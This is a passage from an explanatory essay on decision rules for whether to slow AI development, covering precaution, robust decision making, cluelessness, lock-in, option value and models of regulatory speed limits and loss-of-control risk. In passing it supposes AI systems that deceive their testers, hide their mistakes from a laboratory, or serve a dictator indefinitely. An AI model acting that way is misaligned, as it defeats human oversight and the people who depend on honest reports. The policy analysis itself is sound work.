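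Sunstein also explains why the principle seems to offer guidance anyway. People consider only some of the risks. They notice losses more than missed gains, fear dangers that come easily to mind, and tend to trust nature more than new technology. Someone who has just watched a film about a rogue machine thinks of B and sees slowing as the cautious choice, while a defence official who spends the day reading about a foreign rival thinks of C and sees full speed as cautious.

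Defenders answer that most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. This is a good answer for asbestos, where a ban carried no risk comparable to the disease, but it is less convincing for AI, where many people think both dangers are severe. Steel adds that a minimum standard of evidence doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the harm from the precaution might meet the same standard.

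His own answer is **proportionality**, the idea that a precaution should match the threat. He builds each version of the principle from a kind of harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution, then applies two tests. *Consistency* requires that the version recommending a precaution not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* requires choosing, among the precautions that pass, the one with the smallest drawbacks.

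Applied to AI, this might begin with the version "if an act might possibly lead to catastrophe, avoid it", which recommends slowing because of B. But slowing could also lead to catastrophe under a less careful developer, so this version also recommends against slowing and fails the consistency test. Steel would then raise the standard of evidence until the contradiction disappeared. Suppose the new version requires a scientifically plausible mechanism. If researchers can describe one for B, while the fears about C are mostly speculation, the new version recommends slowing without also recommending against it. The government should then choose the form of slowing that would work with the smallest downsides.

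If the evidence for C is as good as the evidence for B, no version of the principle can consistently recommend slowing. Steel accepts results like this. He says that if no version could consistently recommend the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the principle could not justify the war, whatever the war's supporters said about the threat. The government could still look for a precaution that wouldn't lead to C, such as slowing together with its rivals.

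Steel's version answers Sunstein, at least in principle, because it applies the same standard to the dangers of a precaution as to the danger the precaution guards against. But it loses the appealing simplicity of "better safe than sorry". Anyone who invokes it to argue for slowing AI first has to compare the evidence for two different catastrophes, and experts may disagree about that comparison as much as they do about the probabilities.

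### Robust decision making

All the rules so far choose among given options. **Robust decision making**, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the research organisation RAND around 2000, is mainly a way to find better options. Analysts propose a strategy, use a computer to find the futures in which it fails, and then revise it, whereas they would usually predict the future first and then pick the best act for it.

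Mogensen and Thorstad go through an early example in which Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should subsidise energy-saving technology as well as taxing carbon. The work went roughly like this:

1. They built a computer model of many different energy users, whose choices affected the economy and so each other's later choices.
2. They picked three strategies to compare: a tax, a subsidy, and both together.
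3. They gave each uncertain quantity a plausible range. For example, they could only say that a measure of how energy costs affect growth lay between 0 and 0.1. A search program then chose 1,611 combinations of values to stand for a much larger number of possible futures.
4. They identified the five quantities that mattered most, varied those, and recorded each strategy's regret in each future.
5. They looked for the conditions in which each strategy did well or badly. Tax and subsidy together could beat the tax alone if energy users differed from one another and either the technology paid off more as its use grew or people learned about it by adopting it.
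6. They searched the full set of futures for cases that contradicted this result. When analysts find such cases, they can change the strategies and run the analysis again.

Analysts bring in probabilities late, if at all. Robalino and Lempert mapped which strategy was better for different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that doesn't behave as textbooks assume. A minister using the map would only need to judge which side of the line between strategies the probabilities fell on, not their exact values. The 18.75 per cent in the AI example can serve as a similar dividing line.

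The search for new strategies is probably the most useful part for AI. In the table, full speed fails badly in B and slowing fails badly in C, so an analyst would look for a third plan that avoids both failures. Suppose the government keeps going but builds the means to slow down quickly, and this plan scores 95 in A, 55 in B and 70 in C. Its regrets are then 5, 15 and 10. If the probability of C is 10 per cent, the plan also has the highest expected value whenever the probability of B is between about 9 and 47 per cent.

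But the new scores are made up too, and the 55 depends on somebody noticing the threshold in time to act. If nobody could, the plan would do little better than full speed in B. Because the method relies on simulation, it can show that the choice depends on this assumption but not whether the assumption is true.

All 1,611 futures came from one set of equations about people buying energy, and nobody has an equally good model of how an AI system's abilities and goals lead to a loss of human control. Running a doubtful model thousands of times could produce a false sense of thoroughness. As Mogensen and Thorstad point out, the method is also too new for anyone to know from experience how well it works for very long-run decisions.

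### Settling for good enough

Lempert and colleagues have said that robust decision making does not determine the best strategy, but they tend to recommend a rule for the final choice, which philosophers call **robust satisficing**. To satisfice is to accept a good enough result instead of insisting on the best. The rule favours the act that is good enough across the widest range of futures, or of probabilities.

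It can be tried on the range for B of 5 to 40 per cent. Suppose an expected value of 70 is good enough. Slowing reaches that at every probability in the range. Full speed reaches it only while B is at 28 per cent or below, which covers about two-thirds of the range. Slowing therefore wins. But the result changes with the standard:

| Good enough means at least | Full speed passes on | Slowing passes on | Choice |
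|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 100% of the range | 100% | Tie |
| 70 | 66% | 100% | Slow down |
| 80 | 37% | 29% | Full speed |
| 85 | 23% | 0% | Full speed |

A modest standard for outcomes favours slowing because slowing rarely turns out very badly, while a high one favours full speed because only full speed can turn out very well. This fairly reflects the choice, but someone has to set the standard, and Mogensen and Thorstad have found no guidance from Lempert and colleagues on how to do so.

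Mogensen and Thorstad use an analogy to voting to explain why a rule should settle for good enough instead of favouring the act that is *best* on most of the range. Suppose 60 per cent of voters prefer a mix of carbon tax and subsidy, and 40 per cent prefer the tax alone. The mix wins. But if the ballot lists two versions of the mix, one with a larger subsidy, and its supporters split evenly, each version gets 30 per cent and the tax wins, although most voters like it less. Approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable, usually avoids this.

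The same thing could happen with AI. Slowing is best on about 61 per cent of the range for B. If planners offered two similar versions of slowing and each was best on half of that 61 per cent, full speed would win with 39 per cent. Under a rule that counts every acceptable option, slowing is less likely to lose just because there is more than one version of it.

Mogensen and Thorstad also raise a more basic worry, that the rule may implicitly rely on probabilities after all. To say that an act passes on "66 per cent of the range", someone has to treat equal stretches of the range as equally important, which looks a lot like saying that every value between 5 and 40 per cent is equally likely. If so, the probability of B is the average, 22.5 per cent. We could have used that figure to calculate expected values from the start, and the result would have favoured slowing by 78.5 to 75.5.

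They suggest that the range might describe an opinion that is vague because the evidence is vague, rather than a list of candidates that includes the true probability. In that case, the share of the range isn't a probability of anything. They aren't sure how many people this reply will persuade, and they note that Lempert and colleagues often call the probabilities "unknown", as if there were a true one to find. The reply also fails when analysts count futures instead of probabilities, which is what analysts usually do, because exactly one of those futures will happen.

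Even if the worry is right, the rule may be worth using. Officials who would never agree on a probability for B may agree on what result they could accept and which plans would achieve it. But they can't claim to have avoided judgements about likelihood, because they made one when they chose the range and decided how to count it.

### An application to AI policy

Sarma and colleagues, also at RAND, applied this way of thinking to AI in 2026, using argument instead of a simulation. They sorted policies by how much each depends on when advanced AI arrives. Policies such as hiring technical experts, learning to test AI systems, tracking trends and setting up international forums would be useful whether it came in 2030 or 2050. Others make sense only on a particular timeline, such as strict near-term safety requirements if advanced AI is close, or waiting to see what happens to jobs if it is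 further off.

They don't place a general slowdown on either list. Under their test, where it belongs would probably depend on the timeline, because the losses from slowing down grow the longer the threshold takes to arrive. Their work therefore supports preparing to slow down more clearly than it supports slowing down now.

Sarma and colleagues also examine the popular argument that too little preparation would be far worse than too much. They accept it for dangerous capabilities. If a government builds a testing centre and the danger comes late, it has wasted some money, but if the danger comes early and there is no testing centre, the harm could be severe. They warn, however, that people can use the same argument to defend almost any precaution by pointing to a remote catastrophe. The harm from too much caution is also easy to miss, because nobody can count the inventions that people never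 pursued. Society would give up much more in a long slowdown than by building a testing centre, so a good argument for the centre doesn't automatically justify the slowdown.

They admit that much of this preparation may come too late if advanced AI is only one to four years away, as some leaders of AI companies believe. Choosing policies that do reasonably well in most futures is less attractive if one of those futures is near and much worse than the others.

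### How to spot a rule chosen for its verdict

With this many rules available, people can decide what they want and then find a rule that recommends it, and their argument will sound rigorous. For example, someone can use maximin to argue for slowing AI by leaving out state C, or to argue that full speed is the cautious choice by putting C at −10.

One sign of this is that someone applies a rule to only one case. Someone who applies maximin to AI should be willing to apply it to nuclear power and new vaccines too, or explain how AI is different. Gardiner's conditions are one possible explanation. Saying that AI is especially frightening is not enough, because nuclear power and vaccines also frighten people.

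Another sign is a number just past the point where the verdict changes. If a range for B is judged by its lowest values, one that stops at 20 per cent favours slowing and one that stops at 18 per cent favours full speed. Few people could justify choosing one figure over the other. Anyone who relies on such a result should change each number a little, report when the verdict changes, and add the worst realistic outcome of the act they prefer.

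It also helps to choose the rule before filling in the scores. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose something similar. They want whoever decides to train or deploy an advanced AI system to record how they framed the decision and why, so that auditors can challenge it. They tried their method on an imaginary robot company and on the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but have not yet tested it with real decision-makers. People can still write down a reason that isn't their real one, but a record would at least show whether they changed the rule after seeing the result.

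The choice of rule should depend on what people know. If they can defend a rough probability for B and C, expected value makes the fullest use of that knowledge, and they should say how wrong the guess would have to be to change the answer. If their range of probabilities includes the break-even point, it makes sense to look for a plan that does tolerably well on both sides of it before turning to a more pessimistic rule. Maximin is reasonable when the threat is realistic, the precaution requires little sacrifice and the precaution carries no comparable danger. People who think AI meets those conditions need to argue for the last one in particular, because changing a single score in state C was enough to reverse the maximin result.

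## Decide how to treat long-run effects nobody can list

The payoff table in the last section gave each outcome a single score, as though the important effects would end soon after the threshold. But both slowing AI and continuing at full speed would have effects for centuries, and nobody can predict most of them. If the unpredictable effects are much larger than the predictable ones, they could outweigh the scores in the table, and the choice of decision rule would hardly matter.

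**Cluelessness** means having no idea whether an act's total long-run effects are better or worse than those of the alternative. The philosopher James Lenman made it famous in 2000 as an objection to consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong.

### Do the unknown effects cancel out?

According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, Lenman argues that acts that affect who is born have massive effects that nobody can trace, and that a great many trivial acts help to bring about such acts. The consequences people can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, illustrates this with a German priest's story about his predecessor, Johann Kühberger. As a boy, Kühberger had saved another boy from drowning in the Danube, and he said that the other boy was Adolf Hitler.

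A one-year AI slowdown would shift when millions of people changed jobs, moved house and met their partners. A delay of a few seconds is usually enough to change which sperm fertilises an egg, so after a few generations the world would contain different people because of the slowdown, and nobody knows whether they would include a worse tyrant than the people who would otherwise have been born.

Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* that an act's distant effects don't fade, and that we can't assume the good and bad ones cancel. The number of people whose existence depends on the act grows with each generation, and exact cancellation is very unlikely. Suppose an act has *n* independent effects, each equally likely to make the world one unit better or one unit worse. On average, the total is about 0.8√*n* units from zero, which is 80 units for 10,000 effects and 800 for a million.

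But a decision depends on the *expected* difference between two acts, and Greaves thinks these effects add nothing to it. Helping an old woman across the road could lead, through many accidents of timing, to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century. It is equally plausible that the dictator would appear because nobody helped her. If each possibility has a probability of one in a billion, they cancel and give no reason to help her or not to. Greaves calls such cases simple. The possibility that an AI slowdown leads to a tyrant's birth is also a simple case, since developing AI at full speed could just as easily lead to one.

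Lenman objects that treating such possibilities as equally likely relies on a principle that leads to contradictions, as in Bertrand's chord paradox. Greaves answers that the contradictions rule out only an unrestricted version of the principle, and that medical trials depend on some version of it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would leave even the simple ones unsolved. Greaves's answer is convincing for accidents of birth, because the two stories differ only in which act starts them.

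Other unknown effects have no equally likely opposite to cancel them out. Greaves calls a case complex when people have some reasons to think that one act's unforeseeable effects would tend to be much better than another's, other reasons to think they would tend to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her main example is paying for bed nets that protect children from malaria. Saving children changes the size of the later population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad.

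Greaves counts large government policies as complex, and slowing AI fits her description. A slowdown might give parliaments time to write good, lasting rules. It might also need a powerful enforcement agency that could later turn its powers on the public. There is no equally plausible story in which developing AI at full speed creates the same agency. The arguments for and against trusting such an agency may both be inconclusive, but that doesn't mean it is as likely to abuse its powers as not.

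*Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown's 2014 reply to Lenman, is more hopeful, arguing that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so people have reason to follow strategies based on them. This reasoning works well for common acts such as keeping promises, but nobody has a long record of AI slowdowns to learn from.

Greaves also notices that choosing a degree, a job or whether to have children has the same complex structure, yet most people make these choices without feeling clueless. Anyone who uses cluelessness to dismiss an AI slowdown should therefore explain why it doesn't also stop them from choosing a career.

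### When neither act is better and they aren't equal

One response to complex cases is to settle on a best guess at the probabilities and calculate anyway. Lewis (2023) reports in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* that Greaves considers this possibly correct, while Mogensen calls it naive. Mogensen thinks one exact probability would hide how little people know. He instead uses a range of probabilities and considers the demanding rule from the last section, under which an act has to come out ahead at every probability in the range.

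Mogensen applies the rule to two charities. One grants wishes to seriously ill children at about $7,500 each, and the other distributes bed nets and saves a young child's life for about $4,500. Both might slightly change the chance of human extinction, and so much depends on that chance that even a minute change could outweigh a child's life. Since nobody knows whether either charity raises or lowers it, Mogensen concludes that an impartial donor who follows the rule need not prefer the bed nets, even though they look far better.

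The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose slowing development would reduce the welfare of people alive today by 10 units, and a good long-run future is worth a million units. If slowing might change the chance of that future by anything from −0.01 to +0.05 percentage points, its long-run effect is worth between −100 and +500 units. Subtracting the 10 leaves a range from −110 to +490. The range includes zero, so the rule doesn't rank slowing as better or worse than going full speed.

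The two acts aren't equal either. If they were, any small extra benefit would make slowing the better choice. Here an extra 5 units only moves the range to −105 to +495, which leaves the acts unranked, so one more modest argument about the far future wouldn't settle the choice.

Mogensen admits that he cannot prove the range must be so wide. He also argues only that his decision rule may be correct, and it has a known flaw. Suppose a woman thinks the chance of rain is somewhere between 10 and 80 per cent. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees her $5, but the rule lets her refuse both if they are offered one at a time. A government that judges policies one at a time could similarly reject a slowdown and then a treaty with its rivals, even if it would clearly gain from having both.

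### Expecting surprises without being able to name them

So far the problem has been how to weigh arguments people already have. Another problem is **unawareness**, which means not having thought of some possible outcomes and so having no probability for them. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility only if she could take it into account now, without more evidence or reflection.

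The first example comes from Australia in the 1920s, where people released a moth to eat an invasive cactus. A conservationist who asks only whether the moth will eat the cactus overlooks the chance that it will become a pest itself. This moth controlled the cactus, but some other introduced species caused serious harm. Unforeseen effects can also be good. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904 instead of importing coal, its leaders arguably chose well, though they didn't know about climate change, one of the best reasons for their choice.

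People can often predict that they will become aware of something new without being able to predict what it will be. Steele and Stefánsson argue that this is possible because people learn which kinds of situation tend to hold surprises. They give new technologies such as underground carbon storage as examples, and advanced AI surely belongs with them. A government could add a column to its payoff table for "something nobody has thought of", but it wouldn't know what score to give either act there.

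DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, draws a bleak conclusion from this. He is writing about impartial altruism, which gives weight to everyone an act affects, however distant. His summary, *Cluelessness* (2026), has three premises:

1. To prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, a person needs some reason to expect that an ideal reasoner in her place would judge its total consequences better.
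2. If her picture of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no such reason.
3. Everyone's picture is that coarse, because it leaves out possibilities nobody has thought of and puts very different futures under one label, such as "AI takes over".

Impartial altruism therefore gives no reason to prefer slowing AI to speeding it up, or the reverse. DiGiovanni says other values, including honesty and compassion, can still guide people. So his argument has less force against a government that mainly answers to its own citizens, although that government would also struggle to foresee AI's effects on them.

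DiGiovanni argues against assuming that effects nobody has thought of are as likely to be good as bad and therefore cancel out, because each newly discovered consideration is also evidence about what else people have missed, and this evidence is unlikely to balance exactly. Robi Rahman, commenting on the summary, pointed out that anyone who has such evidence can use it to improve their estimate. DiGiovanni replied that the evidence points in several directions and nobody can say which way it points overall.

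Critics also object that the argument would apply to ordinary decisions, since people overlook things there too. DiGiovanni thinks that in ordinary life people either understand how their actions work or have often succeeded at something similar, and that neither is true of the far future. He is probably right about the year 3000, but his reply is harder to defend for the next ten years of AI, because forecasters have at least been mostly right about the direction of progress.

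West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, treats unaware people as having the relevant facts but not enough time to work out what follows from them. If so, they can keep thinking until they are unlikely to have missed much. This fits the conservationist, who could have remembered that moths can be pests, but not the early industrialists, who could not have worked out the greenhouse effect without science that did not exist yet. If AI's worst surprises are like the greenhouse effect, people will need new evidence as well as time to think.

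In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as they can, held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the competition drew 76 essays, which did not significantly change the minds of the three judges, who included DiGiovanni and Mogensen.

Elliott Thornley won by arguing that people can rule out some acts even if they can't rank the rest. In the last section's table, full speed scored 0 where extra time helps and 80 where a careless rival takes the lead. Slowing scored 70 and 20. Suppose a token slowdown scores 30 and 40. Tossing a coin between the other two acts would average 35 and 50, so the token slowdown is worse in both cases and can be ruled out, whatever their probabilities. The third judge, Jesse Clifton, liked the argument but thought there might still be very little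 reason to choose an act that passes this test. For example, staying at a fairly responsible AI company could be the best choice on one set of probabilities and terrible on another set that favours leaving to campaign for a pause.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, thinks that preferences should come in degrees. He suggests comparing the middles of the acts' ranges. In the earlier example the middle is +190, which favours slowing. Clifton objects that nobody knows where such ranges end. If the bottom of that range were −500 instead of −110, the middle would be −5, which favours full speed.

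The other second-place essay, by someone writing as Impartial Partially, defends a version of **bracketing**, which means basing a decision on the effects people aren't clueless about. This version considers each person's interests separately and ignores anyone for whom the result is unclear. A patient who would miss a cure because of a slowdown is therefore a reason not to slow down, while unknown people in the distant future are mostly ignored. Someone could accept this view and still favour slowing, but they would have to argue from dangers to people they aren't clueless about.

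### Choices that change the chooser

Some outcomes are hard to value even when people can name them. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if a person can't know what it is like until she has had it and it may change what she cares about. Having a child is a standard example. A woman who doesn't want children may become a mother who can't imagine life without them, and it isn't clear whether her current or future preferences should guide the choice. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, by Ji (2026), extends such ideas from individuals to groups.

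Part of this applies to a society facing transformative AI. Suppose in thirty years most people have an AI as their closest friend and say they are happy with it. Their approval wouldn't show that people today were wrong to dislike the prospect, because living that way may have changed what they want from a friend. For the same reason, today's dislike doesn't show the change would be bad.

But a society doesn't have to rely on imagination as much as a prospective parent does. Some towns or volunteers can try a technology first and report back, while nobody can try out having a child of their own. Such trials only work if the effects stay local, which is possible for an unemployment scheme but not for a superintelligence. People can also judge many outcomes without living through them, and can reject an AI dictatorship without knowing what it feels like.

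A society's choice also differs from a person's in who bears the result. Paul suggests that a person can choose a new life to discover what it is like and who they will become. That is reasonable to decide for oneself, but a majority that chose AI for this reason would also be deciding for people who would rather not find out, and for children not yet born. So for a society, the problem is largely about who has the right to decide.

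Ji borrows a distinction from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. People *opt* for a new life when they face it as a large, irrevocable choice, and *drift* into one through inertia or circumstance. Slowing AI development could give a society time to opt. But it could also spread the change over so many small steps that nobody faces the choice, so extra time helps a society opt only if people use it to decide something.

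### Judge effects by how long they last

People who can't list the long-run effects can still try to identify which ones would last. If an effect has the same chance *r* of ending each year, it lasts 1/*r* years on average. A tax with a 10 per cent chance of repeal each year lasts ten years, and a regime with a 0.1 per cent chance of falling each year lasts a thousand. If the tax does ten units of harm a year and the regime does one, the regime does ten times as much harm in total.

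**Lock-in** is the extreme case, in which a set of values or a distribution of power becomes so entrenched that *r* is close to zero. Dictators have depended on soldiers who might refuse orders, and every dictator eventually dies. AI soldiers and officials might never refuse, and each generation of machines could pass the dictator's aims on to the next. A slowdown that prevented this would matter far more than one that delayed some job losses by a year.

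Lock-in can happen without a dictator, because early choices can limit later ones. Historians call this **path dependence**. In trials in the 1840s, trains on Isambard Kingdom Brunel's wide tracks outperformed those on narrower ones. Britain standardised on the narrower gauge anyway, largely because companies had already laid far more of it.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks something similar could happen with AI. She argues that even with no risk of extinction, it might be worth putting a lot of care ahead of maximum speed, because the systems people build now will shape the ones that follow. She would expect events to go quite differently if the first roughly human-level AI were a software copy of a human brain than if it were a system like GPT. Developers who rush accept the first future they can reach, when a different starting direction might have led to a much better one.

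This is a good answer to anyone who thinks caution makes sense only for people who expect extinction, but it supports choosing a direction more than it supports slowing down. A company that trains the same system a year later has probably started down the same path. Grace also doesn't measure how strongly early systems constrain later ones, and some effects might fade as developers replace old designs. The argument is strongest for things that are hard to change, such as who controls the most capable systems.

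DiGiovanni objects more generally to judging effects by their persistence, because people can't reliably steer towards one lasting outcome or tell which would be better. Persistence does show only that an effect is important, not whether it is good or bad. A permanent ban on slavery, for example, is better than one that lapses every ten years. But people need much less foresight to see that a small group shouldn't hold unchecked power forever than to compare two distant civilisations.

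### Does slowing keep options open?

Someone who can't say which future is best may still want to leave the choice to people who know more. The rule "keep options open" seems to favour slowing, because a society can speed up again after slowing down but can't go back after passing a point of no return.

This depends on people learning something in the meantime. *The Learning Trap* (Pandori, 2026) uses simulated agents to test replies to DiGiovanni. In one version, agents explore to discover new possibilities, then act on what they find. One critic accepts that, given enough time, this can work better than keeping to options the agents already know, but objects that nobody knows how much time is enough and that exploring can do harm. Both objections apply to AI development. Researchers may have to build more capable systems to learn how such systems behave, and one of those systems could cross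 the threshold.

Delay can also close options:

- Someone else may take the irreversible step while a cautious country waits.
- A slowdown may create its own lock-in, for example if licences protect today's leading companies from newcomers, who then never get a chance to build safer designs.
- Some opportunities expire. A cure that arrives five years late leaves no options to patients who died in the fourth year.

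Counting options can't settle this. A government that allows fifty similar chatbots has more options than one that allows two very different kinds of AI, but it may have less choice about how the technology develops. An option also has little value if nobody will be able to use it, as with a legal right to switch off the AI that runs a power grid once nobody can run the grid by hand.

Nate Soares, whom DiGiovanni quotes, says that even keeping options open is "part of the bet". A slowdown has unknown effects of its own, so people who favour one can't claim to have avoided the gamble. They can make the slowdown easier to reverse, for instance by having it end after two years unless legislators vote to renew it. Legislators would then have to decide whether they had learned enough to justify another two years.

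## Work out what waiting buys and what it costs

Legislators who vote every two years on renewing a slowdown need a way to judge whether two more years are worthwhile. In that time, people might find out whether a danger is real, or reduce it, but they would go without any benefits faster AI would have brought. Economists and philosophers have estimated both the gains and the losses. Most of the numbers about AI are guesses, but calculating with them shows which guesses the answer depends on.

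### What it is worth to decide later

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that a government could develop but never restore, when nobody yet knew how much people would come to value it undeveloped. A government that leaves the land alone can still build later, so leaving it alone is worth more than an average of the outcomes suggests, provided that people might learn something in the meantime. This extra worth is called **option value**, and even a government that doesn't mind risk should count it. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

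Suppose a technology has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. It is worth 100 if it is safe and −300 if it is dangerous, and nobody can reverse the launch. Waiting a year reduces the value of everything that follows by a tenth. Launching now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 on average.

If the year is certain to reveal any danger, people will launch the technology only if it is safe, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72. If they learn nothing, they face the same gamble a year later, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the chance of learning whether the technology is safe is *q*, waiting is worth 18 + 54*q*. This is more than the 20 from launching now if *q* is above 2/54, or about 4 per cent.

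So waiting for an answer can be worthwhile even if people don't expect to get one. Here, a year without an answer would lose them only 2 points, while an answer might save them from losing 300. This is the best reply to the claim that waiting is pointless because the threshold is so hard to foresee.

The reply depends on the chance of danger, though. If that chance is 5 per cent, launching now is worth 80, and waiting is better only if people are at least 59 per cent likely to learn the answer. If the chance is below about 3 per cent, launching now is better even if a year's wait would certainly settle the question. The reply depends just as much on irreversibility. Suppose the chance of danger is 20 per cent, but people could notice the danger after launch and switch the technology off after losing 20. Launching now would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20 = 76, which beats the 72 from waiting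 for a certain answer.

The same calculation can also justify waiting far longer than anyone intended. Suppose each year brings a 5 per cent chance of an answer. Waiting is the better choice this year, and if no answer comes, it is the better choice next year for the same reason. The answer would take twenty years on average. After several years without one, people should probably lower their estimate of *q*, and once it drops below 4 per cent, launching becomes the better choice.

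Waiting can be worthwhile even if nobody learns whether the technology is dangerous, because people may be able to make it safer. If a year's work cuts the chance of danger from 20 to 10 per cent, the expected value of waiting is 0.9 × (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300) = 54.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

**Learning by waiting** happens while a technology stays as it is. Doctors may need ten years to see whether a drug already on the market causes cancer, and selling more of it wouldn't give them the answer much sooner. **Learning by doing** requires people to build or use more of the technology. Researchers can wait to see whether people who confide in today's chatbots become lonelier, but they may have to build a much more capable model to find out whether it would deceive its testers.

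Option value is usually an argument for learning by waiting. Suppose instead that people can learn about the technology in the worked case only by running a small trial this year. The trial earns nothing if the technology is safe, loses 30 if it is dangerous, and shows which it is. It is worth 72 − 0.2 × 30 = 66, compared with 20 for launching and 18 for waiting. But if a dangerous technology would do its full damage during the trial, the trial is worth only 72 − 0.2 × 300 = 12, making it the worst of the three choices.

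Companies that buy AI face a similar choice with lower stakes. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a firm can deploy AI fully, run a pilot or wait. A pilot is better than waiting exactly when what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs. Greater uncertainty about future AI makes both piloting and waiting more attractive relative to full deployment. But Tewari, who works for a venture capital firm, assumes that a company can abandon its pilot and lose only what it spent. People who want to slow down advanced AI doubt that its developers can count on being able to stop without further losses.

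### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

A regulator also faces the difficulty that AI companies know more about their models than it does and would bear only part of any harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, look for a rule that works despite this. In their model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and a company can scale it up but can't scale it back down. The company learns both by waiting and by doing. It is at least as willing to take risks as society is, because it escapes some of the harm or captures an outsized share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned in private or how much risk it would accept.

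The regulator could tax the technology, cap its final size or combine the two in many ways. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee from an **adaptive speed limit**, which caps how far the company may have scaled up by each date and changes as public evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would scale up if it ran the technology itself and had only the public evidence.

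The proof has two parts. First, no rule can guarantee a better result than the path the regulator would have chosen, because the company might know nothing beyond the public evidence. Second, this rule always does at least as well as that path. If the company goes as fast as the cap allows, society gets the regulator's path. If it goes slower, it has probably seen something worrying enough to restrain a company that likes risk more than society does, so society would want it to hold back too. For example, a laboratory that is allowed to triple the size of its training runs this year might discover in private that its latest model hides mistakes, and decide only to double their size.

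When the technology has a finite number of levels, this is also the only rule that both has the guarantee and would never give the regulator good reason to abandon it later. That is useful because governments can't bind their successors. The result still holds if safety work can turn a bad technology into a good one while people wait.

However, the guarantee protects against ignorance about the *company*. The regulator still has to supply its own probability that the technology is bad. In the worked case, a regulator who puts that probability at 2 per cent values launching now at 92 and waiting at no more than 88, so its speed limit would allow full speed. One who puts it at 20 per cent would wait if it had even a modest chance of learning more. The theorem supports either regulator's speed limit, so someone who thinks nobody can give the probability of a dangerous threshold can't use the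 theorem to say how fast AI should go.

The result also depends on the company being at least as willing to take risks as society is. This seems a safe assumption about most AI companies, but a company might hold back a useful technology if it feared lawsuits more than the public feared the technology, and a speed limit can't make the company release it sooner.

### When nobody knows how well safety research works

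Extra time also helps people make AI safer, but how much it helps depends on how fast safety research progresses. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, treats that speed as the main unknown and imagines a regulator who makes two promises. The first is to keep the monthly risk that people permanently lose control of AI under a ceiling. The second is to delay no advance by more than a year, so that a rival can't take the lead.

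The model has two kinds of danger. **State hazard** builds up with time spent at a level of capability, because the longer a system runs, the more chances it has to do harm. **Step hazard** comes from each advance to a higher level, because nobody yet knows how the new system will behave.

Slowing down adds to the hazard that builds up each month but not to the hazard from each step. Suppose a company has ten levels to climb. Each step adds 0.02 to a running total of hazard, and each month at any level adds 0.01. At one level a month, the total reaches 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A total of *H* means a 1 − *e*^(−*H*) probability of catastrophe, which here is 26 per cent. At half the speed, the steps still add 0.2 but the months now add 0.2 as well, and the probability rises to 33 per cent. If the company uses the extra months for research that halves both kinds of hazard, the probability falls to 18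 per cent.

Slowing down can increase the danger if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, limiting capability research so that it finishes a year late raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in Gan's main scenario. An early year-long pause lowers it by 4.7 points even without any learning, because the company's computing power keeps growing during the pause and the company later spends less time at the dangerous levels. This assumes that rushing through those levels doesn't make each step riskier, which many people who worry about AI would reject.

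#### A year of research first

The scenario covers the period between an AI that fully automates programming and one that beats top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Without any protection, the final system's monthly danger would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it nearly six times. At the productivity that Gan fits to the scenario, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company does only safety research. The company therefore needs about 17 months for this research, and a year's delay would give it 30 months instead of 18.

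If research is less than 57 per cent as productive as this, the job takes more than 30 months and no rule can keep both promises. Gan also has a rule that does keep them whenever research is at least 69 per cent as productive:

1. For a year, the company stops advancing and puts all its computing power into safety research.
2. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so it can repeat the full-speed path a year late with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half.
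3. It puts everything left over into safety research until it reaches the final level.

Between 57 and 69 per cent, nobody knows whether any rule works. At 69 per cent, this rule leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent in the full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value that AI services would have given them over five years. That five-year figure doesn't show that they get nothing for the first two and a half years.

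Better evidence about how productive safety research is would make the promise much easier to keep. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the fitted level, the company would need to stop for only 7.5 months and could go on serving customers afterwards. Customers would lose 4.1 per cent of five-year value and about half of two-year value, and the chance of catastrophe would again be 8 per cent.

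#### How far to trust the numbers

The 75 per cent, the 18 months and the year of permitted delay are judgements by the AI Futures Project. The project also judged that a system of outside risk assessments would cut the 75 per cent to about 40 per cent, and Gan fitted the productivity of research to that judgement. Gan chose several other figures for illustration. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

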